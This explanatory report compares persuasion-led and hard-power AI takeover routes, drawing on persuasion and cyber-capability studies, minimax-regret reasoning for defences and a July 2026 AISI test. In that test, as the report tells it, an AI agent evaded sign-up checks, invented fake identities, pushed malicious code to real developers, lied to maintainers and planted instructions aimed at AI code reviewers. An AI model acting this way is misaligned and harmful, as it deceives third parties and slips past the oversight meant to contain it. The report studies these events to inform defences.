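# AI safety defences that hold against both persuasion-led and hard-power takeover

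## The two routes to takeover and the doubt about which matters more

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems gain control over the decisions that govern a country or the world, and people can no longer take that control back. This has never happened. Researchers who study the possibility usually start from a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. To take over, such a system would also need a route to power, because it could have unintended goals but no way to act on them.

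In a persuasion-led takeover, the AI gains control mainly by getting people to hand over power or to use it on the AI's behalf. In a hard-power takeover, it gains control mainly by cyber, physical or economic means that need no one's consent. The distinction depends on whether people consent, even if they have little idea what they are agreeing to. An AI adviser that lies to people so that they grant it authority has therefore taken the persuasive route.

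Suppose a finance ministry uses an AI system to summarise documents and draft policy options. For two years the system's forecasts beat those of the officials, and the minister gradually stops reading the original documents. The system then recommends moving two sceptical officials to other posts, for reasons that sound reasonable. Later it requests authority to act without sign-off in emergencies, and gets it. The people who still have the power to refuse the system now know too little about its work to see why they should.

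A hard-power takeover attempt might begin when a model inside an AI company finds a flaw in the software confining it and copies itself to outside servers. It could then hack into banks to steal money, rent more computers, and disable the electricity and telephone networks that the authorities would need to trace it and shut it down.

In a mixed route, an AI uses persuasion to make force possible, or the reverse. It might convince an engineer that a security rule is holding up an urgent repair, then use the exception the engineer grants to seize the servers. Or it might steal an official's private messages and use them to persuade the official. In July 2026, an AI agent combined both methods on a small scale during a security test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

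Hard power can be cyber, physical or economic. Cyber means include breaking into computers, altering the data they hold and disabling the systems they run. An AI can use these without a body and can make many attempts at once. Physical means include robots, weapons, factories and pathogens, and an AI needs machinery or human help to use them. Economic means include money, ownership and control over essential goods. An AI can use one kind of power to gain another, for example by stealing account details to get money, then using the money to buy hardware or hire people. All three kinds require resources that defenders can try to keep out of its reach. Hiring people is close to persuasion, since a courier who accepts a delivery job has agreed to do it but knows nothing about the takeover.

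### How predictable and steerable people are

A planner choosing between these routes would care how reliably each one works. Software is easier to attack reliably than a person. A flaw in one copy of a program exists in every identical copy, and an attacker can practise in private until the attack succeeds. The attacker has no copy of a person to practise on, and a person remembers a failed attempt and may mention it to a colleague.

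Which route matters more depends largely on whether an AI could predict how a given message would affect a given person, and whether any message would get that person to do what the AI wants. If both are true, persuasion looks attractive because it is quiet, often lawful, and gives the AI the use of institutions and physical infrastructure that people already run. If not, every conversation risks exposure, and an AI would do better to rely on means that bypass human judgement. Much of the disagreement about which route deserves more defence is therefore about how predictable and persuadable people are.

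The online forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues bluntly that people are easy to influence. It points out that Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte used only human abilities to gain enough power to order the building of whatever infrastructure they wanted. An AI, it argues, could back many ambitious people, drop the ones who fail and wait for a crisis. Critics answer that dictators are still constrained by other powerful people, and that most of them got lucky. The essay replies that Stalin was constrained too and still got the atomic bomb, and that backing many people reduces the need for luck.

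The historical examples are weaker evidence for takeover by persuasion alone than they appear. Lenin and Bonaparte both took office backed by armed men, so they are examples of the mixed route. The examples also include only people who succeeded. The essay concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, and nobody knows how many times an AI could fail before someone noticed the pattern.

Its other, more recent evidence is that some chatbot users have come to act in what they take to be the chatbot's interest, seriously harming their own lives, a condition that commentators call "AI psychosis". The writer accepts that these users are probably more mentally ill than average but expects stronger models to affect more ordinary people. One commenter doubted that the group matters much for takeover because, in their experience, the young technical professionals who would be most useful to an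 AI as helpers seemed resistant to such attachments. Neither the writer nor the commenter gives figures for how common these attachments are.

A subtler argument doesn't assume that the AI is unusually persuasive. An AI that gives good advice in one field after another earns trust by being useful, much as the system in the finance ministry did. Decision-makers also come to depend on it for information, because it writes the summaries they read, and it may then be able to influence their decisions without having to win an argument.

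On the other side, the essay reports a friend's view that there is "mostly an efficient market for power", because anyone who gains an unusual advantage attracts rivals, and people who meet a new trick learn to recognise it. A society also does not become compromised in a minute, as a computer can. A commenter added that persuasion has long affected human reproductive success, so evolution has probably already made human brains good at it, whereas nothing comparable shaped them for mathematics. On that view, AI should overtake people in mathematics and programming well before it does in persuasion.

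Sceptics also point out that many human technical advisers have their own aims, exaggerate the threats in their field and sway the politicians who rely on them, yet do not end up ruling. The comparison holds as long as politicians can still follow the argument and consult someone who disagrees. It fails if events move so fast, or become so technical, that leaders defer on every question. Some sceptics grant this and object only to the word "persuasion", since the real driver would be the AI's competence. The label makes little difference to a defender, because people who hand over power out of justified respect for an adviser's ability are still consenting to it.

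### What the persuasion experiments found

Most of the measured evidence concerns political opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study, a collaboration between AISI and several universities. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, discussed the issue by text with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and then rated the statements again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, and compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

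The average condition moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved it by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. Conversation moved opinion 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word written message. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Model size mattered less than many had feared. A tenfold increase in computing power for training was associated with a gain of 1.59 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, differing only in the later stages of training, were 3.5 points apart. The most persuasive instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which worked better than moral appeals or storytelling. Raters judged 29.7 per cent of claims inaccurate in the most persuasive condition, compared with 16.0 per cent in the average condition. The falsehoods seem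 to be a by-product of making many claims, because telling one model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

Personalisation, the feature that worries the public most, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. The team tested it by giving models the participant's own reasons for holding a view, and by training models on such reasons together with details like age and party. Other researchers disagree about how far this generalises. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study that found messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects. An assistant also learns far more about someone over a year of daily work than a short profile contains, so the low figure offers little reassurance about assistants that people have used for a long time.

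A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with laypeople, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. AI beat every group. It led the debaters by 4.6 points, even though they had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the AI was limited to human length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters.

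This suggests that the AI's present advantage is mostly volume, which a defender can limit. In the same experiments, participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which counts against the idea that people quickly learn to see through a persuader. But among participants the team surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Opinions are also easy to change, but a takeover would need people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) covers experiments in which models urged participants to sign real petitions, and it starts from the premise that changes in attitude often don't match changes in behaviour. In the contest with professional canvassers, AI raised charity donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers, though neither effect was detectable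 four and a half months later. The effect was larger in the shopping experiment of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), where 61.2 per cent of participants chose a sponsored product when a model promoted it, compared with 22.4 per cent under ordinary search placement. Most did not notice the steering.

AI persuasion had little effect outside paid conversations on a set topic in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The study gave 3,160 people a working chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group that had a single open argument with a chatbot at the end of the study. Four in ten people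 in the covert group never encountered the argument, and those with more exposure were no more persuaded. Users in that group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

That last result is the best experimental support so far for the claim that people push back. It is limited, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge, because the chatbot worked under deliberately restrained instructions and participants knew they were in a study. The chatbot had little effect when it slipped politics into talk about something else, whereas the shopping assistant had a large effect on people who had come to it for a recommendation and were about to decide. This suggests that the danger lies in AI that advises people on decisions they are about to make, as an AI adviser in a company or ministry would.

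### Measured cyber ability

Cyber is by far the best measured of the hard-power means. AISI tracks a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured in hours of a human expert's time. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months by February 2026. Two newer models then beat that trend as well. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed the six longest tasks, each eight hours or longer, on every attempt, so the test had become too easy to give a reliable upper figure.

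AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must take over step by step without human help.

| Range | Network | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small and undefended; attacker starts inside | Claude Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 attempts; GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Small and undefended; attacker starts inside | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
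| Zero Energy | Stronger security controls; no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra, every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol, none |

The Zero Energy results date from 1 December 2026. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models found paths that the designers had not put there. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

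Evidence on whether AI can break into well-defended targets is mixed. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold, which covers attacks on hardened real-world systems without human intervention. SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's tests the model found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and gained full control of a hardened operating system by chaining several flaws. The security firm Irregular judged in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The model also scored only 52 per cent on evasion, practically the same as its predecessor.

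Real-world attackers have so far used AI to work faster and at larger scale. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen AI-driven attacks increase since September, all of them exploiting familiar weaknesses. A week later Peter Haigh argued, in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in the leading models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

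### Much stronger systems

The steep cyber curve and the 0.034 standard deviations suggest that hard power is the route to worry about, which may well be right for today's models. But they are weak evidence about which route will matter more for much stronger models.

The persuasion studies measure average effects on thousands of strangers making low-stakes choices. A takeover might need only a handful of well-placed people, whom an AI could work beside for months, and we cannot tell from an average shift of ten points whether the most persuadable administrator in a company would hand over a password. The gain of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computing was measured in short conversations with models available by mid-2025, so it cannot be extrapolated to a system that plans a campaign over a year. Experiments on individuals also cannot reproduce the response of rivals, journalists and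 courts, on which the optimistic view depends. The studies could also lead us to overestimate the risk. Hackenburg and colleagues note that influential theories of communication predict hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded, and a stronger model might reach them.

Cyber results have a different gap, because breaking into an unwatched network falls far short of holding power against people who know they are under attack, can unplug machines, and have capable AI of their own. No comparable series of measurements exists for physical or economic means, which a hard-power takeover would probably need after the break-ins.

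The two bodies of evidence may also differ partly because hacking is easier to score than persuasion. A computer can check at once whether an attack worked, so developers can train and test on the result millions of times, while the effects of persuasion take weeks or months to observe. This is some reason to expect hacking to improve first. But the two routes may not stay separate, because an AI that can read a company's private messages has far more information about whom to persuade, and how, than any chatbot in these experiments had.

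## Deciding what counts as a no-regret defence

Someone who has to fund defences now cannot wait for researchers to settle whether persuasion or force is the likelier route to takeover. They can look instead for measures worth having in either case, often called "no-regret" measures. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) makes the general case for this kind of planning, arguing that when the evidence fits several theories, a planner can still choose coherently without accepting one of them. He warns against "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. But "no-regret" has several meanings, and a defence can meet one definition but not another.

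### A phrase from climate policy

In January 1989 the US secretary of state, James Baker, told the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, that governments probably should not wait until scientists had resolved every uncertainty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *40-Nation Environmental Panel*, he also wanted the first steps to be justifiable on their own merits. Energy efficiency was the usual example, because it would cut carbon dioxide emissions and would make the United States less dependent on foreign oil even if the warming never came. The IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, warned that efficiency would not be enough.

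George H. W. Bush's administration turned this idea into its "No Regrets" policy. Its 1992 climate plan mostly collected programmes the government already wanted for other reasons, such as saving energy and reducing air pollution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Climate Change Policy* (2009). Officials forecast that US greenhouse gas emissions would rise by between 1.4 and 6 per cent from 1990 to 2000, compared with 13 per cent under business as usual, but emissions rose by 14.3 per cent.

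The Clinton administration expanded the same approach and also missed its target. It blamed unexpected economic growth and Congress's failure to fund the programmes fully, so the figures don't prove that the measures achieved nothing. But measures that pay for themselves can still be far too small for the problem, and someone who adopts only no-regret defences against AI runs the same risk.

The IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, part of its 2001 assessment, later defined the term exactly, as ways of cutting emissions that have a negative net cost because their other benefits are larger than their costs. By convention, the calculation leaves out the climate damage that the cuts would prevent, so even someone who doubts the threat of climate change has no financial reason to oppose a measure that passes. An AI defence passes the equivalent test if its benefits, not counting any from preventing a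 takeover, are larger than its costs.

Economists have long disputed how many such measures exist. "Top-down" models of the whole economy assume that it already uses its resources as efficiently as it can, so in these models every cut in emissions costs something. "Bottom-up" studies look at the equipment and practices in each industry, usually assume that there is waste to remove, and often find savings. The IPCC (2007) listed three possible sources of savings: market failures such as poor information, side benefits such as cleaner air, and new tax revenue that lets a government cut more damaging taxes. Kotchen, Rising and Wagner (2023) found that the bottom-up approach favoured by the IPCC still gives considerably lower costs than the leading top-down models.

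If a security measure is supposed to pay for itself, why hasn't the company already bought it? The manager who would pay for tighter access controls may not be the one who loses money when an ordinary thief gets in, or nobody may have added up the losses. But the estimate may also be too generous. The IPCC noted that most studies of no-regret options had left out some of the costs of implementing them. For a security measure, those would include training, the hours staff spend waiting for approval, and arguments about exceptions.

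### Low-regret and robust choices

Planners who prepare for floods and heatwaves distinguish no-regrets measures from low-regrets ones. The UK Climate Impacts Programme's guide *Identifying adaptation options* (2007) describes no-regrets options as worthwhile whatever the extent of climate change. Mending leaky water mains is one example. Low-regrets options cost relatively little and may bring large benefits, but mainly if the climate changes as projected. An example is a new building with room for extra ventilation and drainage, which wastes a little of the owner's money if summers stay cool. The Canadian report *Degrees of Change* defines low-regret similarly, as a cost so small that few people would mind having paid it unnecessarily.

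In practice the terms overlap. Suzanne Martin's *Examples of 'no-regret', 'low-regret' and 'win-win' adaptation actions* (2023) collected the definitions that British public bodies used, and one official committee had a single definition for both no-regrets and low-regrets measures. The City of London's plan lists rainwater collection under all three terms. Studying it for the City's own properties is no-regret, requiring it in new developments is low-regret, and studying it for buildings, gardens and open spaces is "win-win", meaning it also serves some other goal.

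In the strict sense, a defence is no-regret if, in every situation considered, it leaves its owner no worse off than doing nothing would, even when no AI attack comes. Fixing well-known software flaws probably qualifies at most companies, because it also keeps out human criminals.

A low-regret defence has small but nonzero regret in every situation considered. Suppose the finance ministry with the AI adviser pays two officials to keep reading the original documents. If the adviser turns out to be reliable, the ministry has wasted part of their salaries, but that is much less than it would lose if the adviser were deceiving it and nobody could tell.

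A measure can also be cheap today and still cause regret because it prevents a better one later. The IPCC mentions a broader definition of no-regrets that would exclude such measures, but adds that researchers studying emissions cuts have not adopted it. The broader definition matters for AI because a company might save money by letting one supplier's AI do all its monitoring, then find that it cannot easily replace that AI. *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* treats no-regret strategies as one of five ways to handle uncertainty, alongside reversible choices and safety margins.

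Robust decision making is a broader method for choosing when experts disagree about the basic facts. In *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues (2012) define "deep uncertainty" as a situation in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces work, how likely the outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters. They give the example of an engineer planning waterworks in Ghana, where one climate model predicts 20 per cent more rain by the end of the century and another predicts 30 per cent less. Averaging the models doesn't help. For India, half of them predict more rain and half predict less, so the average shows no change. Similarly, a defender who plans for a midpoint between persuasion-led and hard-power takeover could be unprepared for either.

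In robust decision making, analysts test a proposed plan against many possible futures, find the ones in which it fails, and change the plan. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends this method for AI companies' safety policies, arguing that plans that depend on one forecast lead to gridlock when people cannot agree on the forecast and to overconfidence when events depart from it. A robust plan is not necessarily no-regret, because it can be expensive and still count as robust if it performs acceptably in most of the futures.

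AI researchers also use "no-regret" in an unrelated sense, for a kind of learning algorithm that makes a choice repeatedly and observes the result each time. Its regret is how much worse it did than if it had stuck to the single best choice throughout. The algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. This guarantee depends on having many rounds to learn from losses, so it offers no assurance about a takeover, which might happen only once.

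### Measuring regret

The rule most useful for comparing defences is minimax regret, which *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) traces to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, gives the exact formula. The regret of option *a* in situation *s* is the best value obtainable in *s* minus the value of *a* in *s*:

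R(a, s) = max over b of V(b, s) − V(a, s)

Here *b* ranges over every available option, including *a*. The planner calculates each option's regret in every situation and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the planner measures outcomes as losses, regret is the option's loss minus the smallest loss that any option would have given in that situation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attempted takeover by either route does 100 units of damage to an organisation with no defences. A persuasion-only defence costs 5 units and cuts the damage from a persuasion attempt to 20, but does nothing against force. A force-only defence costs the same and does the reverse. A shared defence costs 8 units and cuts the damage to 40 on either route. Each cell in the table gives the total loss, with the regret in brackets.

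| Option | Persuasion attempt | Force attempt | No attempt | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 (75) | 100 (75) | 0 (0) | 75 |
| Persuasion-only defence | 25 (0) | 105 (80) | 5 (5) | 80 |
| Force-only defence | 105 (80) | 25 (0) | 5 (5) | 80 |
| Shared defence | 48 (23) | 48 (23) | 8 (8) | 23 |

If a persuasion attempt comes, the smallest possible loss is 25, so the shared defence, with a loss of 48, has a regret of 23. It is by far the best choice overall, although it is not the best in any single situation. The two specific defences are slightly worse than doing nothing, because an owner who guesses the wrong route suffers the full damage and also loses the 5 units spent on the defence.

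Yet the shared defence is not strictly no-regret, because it leaves the defender 8 units worse off when no attack comes. A defence can also be strictly no-regret but do badly on minimax regret. For example, a free notice warning staff that AI advisers can mislead them might reduce the damage from either kind of attempt from 100 to 95. The notice would be strictly no-regret, since nobody is ever worse off for having it, but its greatest regret would be 70. "No-regret" compares a defence with doing nothing, while minimax regret compares it with the best option available.

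In Manski's terms, the notice "weakly dominates" doing nothing, meaning it is at least as good in every situation and better in some. Nearly all decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated option, so a true no-regret defence is easy to justify. But no option in the table dominates another. Minimax regret is one of several reasonable rules for choosing in such cases, and Manski writes that there is no clearly best way to choose.

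Minimax regret is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose the organisation could prevent any attempt by banning AI altogether, but would lose 40 units of work in every situation. Under maximin, it would choose the ban over the shared defence, because the ban's worst loss is 40 and the shared defence's is 48. Under minimax regret, it would choose the shared defence, because the ban has a regret of 40 if no attempt was ever coming. This is a good reason to use regret when defending against a threat that may never appear.

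### Buying both specific defences

An organisation could also buy both the persuasion-only and force-only defences. That costs 10 units and cuts the damage to 20 on either route, so the losses are 30, 30 and 10. The regrets are 5, 5 and 10, so the greatest is 10, less than half the shared defence's 23. Doubt about the route therefore does not by itself justify choosing a shared defence.

A tight budget can justify the shared defence. An organisation with only 8 or 9 units to spend can afford it but not both specific defences. This range is narrow and exists only because of the prices in the example. It would be wider if each specific defence needed its own specialists and equipment while the shared one used staff and systems the organisation already had.

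The other justification for a shared defence is that a mixed attack can evade both specific defences. In the earlier example of the engineer and the urgent repair, a reviewer who checks the AI's advice for manipulation finds an ordinary request. The intrusion alarm doesn't go off because an authorised engineer gave the AI access to the servers. A shared defence that limits what the AI can reach, regardless of how it got permission, might still work.

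Suppose the shared defence limits the loss from a mixed attack to 48 and no other option does better. If an organisation with both specific defences would lose 80, its regret is 32 and the shared defence is the better choice. The two choices are equal at a loss of 71, and below that, both specific defences together are better. An organisation that can afford both therefore needs to find out how they perform against a mixed attack before it chooses the shared one.

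Minimax regret can also mislead a planner because adding an option that the rule would never choose can change which of the other options it picks. In the original three situations, for example, someone might propose spending the money on a risky AI product that would earn 20 units if no attempt came but lose 150 in an attempt of either kind. The product's greatest regret is 125, so the rule would not choose it. But it is now the best option when no attempt comes, which adds 20 to the regret of every other option in that situation. The greatest regret of buying both defences rises to 30, while that of the shared defence rises only to 28, so the rule now picks the shared defence.

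Decision theorists call this a failure of "independence of irrelevant alternatives". They have recognised it as a weakness since Savage's paper, and it is very widespread, according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. However, adding a dominated option cannot change the ranking of the others, as *Maximin Safety* (2015) explains. A planner can guard against the problem by fixing the list of options before calculating, then checking whether removing a far-fetched one changes which option ranks first.

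### The objection that regret ignores probabilities

Minimax regret ignores how likely each situation is. If the chance of any takeover attempt were 1 in 100, the average loss would be 1 unit for doing nothing, 8.4 for the shared defence, and 10.2 for both specific defences. A planner who was sure of that probability and wanted the lowest average loss would do nothing. Critics add that a single far-fetched disaster on the list can determine the choice.

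The usual reply is that the planner doesn't have reliable probabilities. The objection is right about planners who do, and some planners have at least a rough idea of the probabilities. For these planners, Manski describes a compromise that statisticians call Γ-minimax regret (Γ is the Greek letter gamma). The planner sets a lower and an upper limit on each probability, works out each option's average regret under the probabilities within those limits, and picks the option whose highest average is lowest.

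If the planner is confident that the chance of an attempt is no more than 5 in 100, doing nothing is the best option. Its average regret is at most 3.75, while every other option's can reach at least 8.75. Suppose instead that the planner can only put the chance between 20 and 60 in 100, and has no idea which route an attempt would take. The highest average regret is then 45 for doing nothing, 50 for either specific defence alone, 17 for the shared defence and 9 for both specific defences together. The top of the ranking is the same as under plain minimax regret. The objection is therefore strongest when there is good evidence that an attempt is very unlikely, and it weakens as the range of believable probabilities widens.

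Uncertainty about which route the AI would take matters even if an attempt is certain. In that case, the persuasion-only defence would beat the shared one on average only if the chance that the AI would use persuasion was above about 71 per cent. That much confidence in either route seems hard to justify for much stronger systems when the evidence comes from short conversations with strangers and break-ins on unwatched networks.

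There is no formula for deciding which far-fetched disasters belong on the list, but a sensible minimum is to ask anyone who proposes one to explain, step by step, how it could happen.

### Four questions to ask of any measure

Real measures seldom come with figures as neat as these, but a planner can get at the same information by asking four questions.

1. What does it do on each route? The answer should cover persuasion, force and mixed attacks separately, because a single score can hide a gap. Averaged over the two kinds of attempt in the table, the persuasion-only defence cuts losses from 100 to 65, which sounds respectable for something that does nothing at all against force.

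2. What does it cost if no attack comes? This includes the purchase price, but also delays, extra staff time and any useful work that the AI can no longer do.

3. What else is it good for? A rule that two people must approve large payments also catches fraud and typing errors. If the shared defence brought everyday benefits worth 8 units, it would pay for itself and become strictly no-regret. Following the IPCC's convention, the planner should leave any reduction in takeover risk out of this answer.

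4. Who can switch it off? The table assumes that each defence is still running when the attack comes. If the AI could talk an administrator into disabling the shared defence, a persuasion attempt would do the full 100 units of damage on top of the 8 already spent. The regret would be 83, higher than for any option in the table, including doing nothing.

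## A real case in which one AI agent used both routes

Whether to use one shared defence or two specific ones depends partly on how each performs against a mixed attack, but few mixed attacks have been documented. The clearest example so far comes from AISI's tests in July 2026. An AI agent tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project, then invented people to talk the stranger into accepting it. The agent was trying to solve a test, not to gain power, and it failed. It ran into several real defences, each covering a different part of the attack.

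### How a test turned into an attack

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It tested seven models over 122 runs, including 43 with Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each run was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data from the range. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

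According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a skilled human attacker would. The testers had also switched off the developers' cyber filters, which normally block dangerous behaviour. The public cannot use either model in this configuration, so the results are a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

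Most runs went as planned, but in 10 runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent between 25 and 28 July.

That agent's instructions had wrongly put the intended path through the network off limits. The agent tried permitted methods first and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The agent guessed that the machine downloaded software from a particular project there, and that malicious code added to the project would end up on the machine. It never properly verified the guess, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out. The project belonged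 to developers who had nothing to do with the test.

Anyone can propose a change to a project like this, but the agent needed a maintainer, one of the people who look after the code, to approve its change. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the agent evaded GitHub's sign-up checks, opened an account, submitted the malicious change and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user. An outside developer examined other code the agent had uploaded and warned the maintainers that it was malicious.

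Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the agent didn't stop and told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". It created another false identity and used it to vouch for the change in emails to the maintainers and endorse it in the public discussion. When a reviewer pointed out problems, the agent called them an "honest mistake", pretended to correct them and tried to add the malicious code again.

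The agent used its technical skill to get a false identity for persuading people, and the persuasion was meant to get its code onto a computer it could not reach directly.

Other runs showed parts of the same pattern. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic examined eight more Mythos 5 runs and found that in five of them the agent expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions to steer the reviewer. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. The testers had meant these runs to be independent, but open internet access let agents pass information from one run to another.

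### Which defences worked and which were missing

A human maintainer refused to approve the change, even though what appeared to be several people supported it. This refusal was the defence that directly countered the social part of the attack. It was a fairly easy case, because the agent was a newcomer with no history on the project, unlike an AI adviser that has given a ministry good forecasts for two years. The outside developer had also warned the maintainers, so we can't tell what they would have decided without that warning.

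The outside developer countered the technical part. The developer suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. This also helped counter the social part, because the maintainers could weigh the test result against the agent's reassurances.

The first of AISI's own defences to work was a general network alert. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that people use to hide where internet traffic comes from. The alert responded to a technical sign and would have missed a persuasive email sent in the ordinary way. Staff discovered the social part only because they followed up the alert by reading what the agent had been doing. By then the unsanctioned activity had been going on for up to three days.

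AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. A shutdown blocks both routes, since an agent that isn't running can't break into computers or write to anyone. But this one may have come too late to affect the worst attempt. According to Bot Mutiny's account of Anthropic's findings, that run ended when the agent used up its token budget, a cap on the amount of text it could process, while it was still pressing the maintainers.

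AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and it did not limit which outside sites the agents could contact. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The records contained a warning sign. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, a second AI that was summarising Mythos 5's reasoning apparently refused to continue because the content involved deceiving maintainers. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on Fable 5, its generally available model, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. This is a developer's judgement of its own product, and the incident could not test it because the filters were off.

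The most serious gap was in the social defences. AISI's working defences were all technical or took effect after a technical alarm. The people who resisted the persuasion were strangers who did not know about the test. An organisation that runs AI agents cannot count on outsiders to be this careful.

The incident gives some support to no-regret measures, which would be worth having even if no AI had ever misbehaved. Software projects review proposed changes to catch mistakes, programmers isolate suspicious files because of human criminals, and institutions monitor their networks for thieves. However, AISI wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

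Restricting internet access would have been a more dependable defence, but the agents needed the internet to fetch tools, and the tests are less realistic without it. AISI had accepted the risk of allowing access with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It has since committed to running such evaluations offline until it has stronger controls. It is also adding real-time monitoring and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

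AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, although some of the actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. By early August, it had also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations to see whether it had missed anything similar, iTnews reported.

### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had often described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, better information might have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI by replaying the incident with altered facts (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026).

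During long tasks, when an agent's record of its work grows too long, software condenses it into a summary and the agent continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then made up to 16 further edits to indicate that the maintainers were real outsiders. In separate edits, they wrote that the agent was on the live public internet, that the maintainers were not authorised targets, and that the attack would have consequences for real people. Mythos 5 then resumed the task for up to 50 turns, while another program with no internet access simulated the outside world's responses.

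With all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 kept attacking in all 25 samples. The researchers counted it as attacking if it completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer. They then added to the summary a section whose heading was an instruction not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The explicit order stopped the attack in 22 of 25 samples, while a long list of reasons against it had stopped none. Three failures in 25 still make the order a weak barrier, and with so few samples the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. Järviniemi and colleagues note that testers would usually put such a limit in the main instructions, not in a summary of earlier work, so the rate might be different in practice.

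The researchers also stopped at the same point and asked Mythos 5 about the situation. After about four edits, it said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task's limits. Further edits made its answers more accurate but did not change how often it attacked. It could evidently recognise the problem when asked and still attack when it returned to the task.

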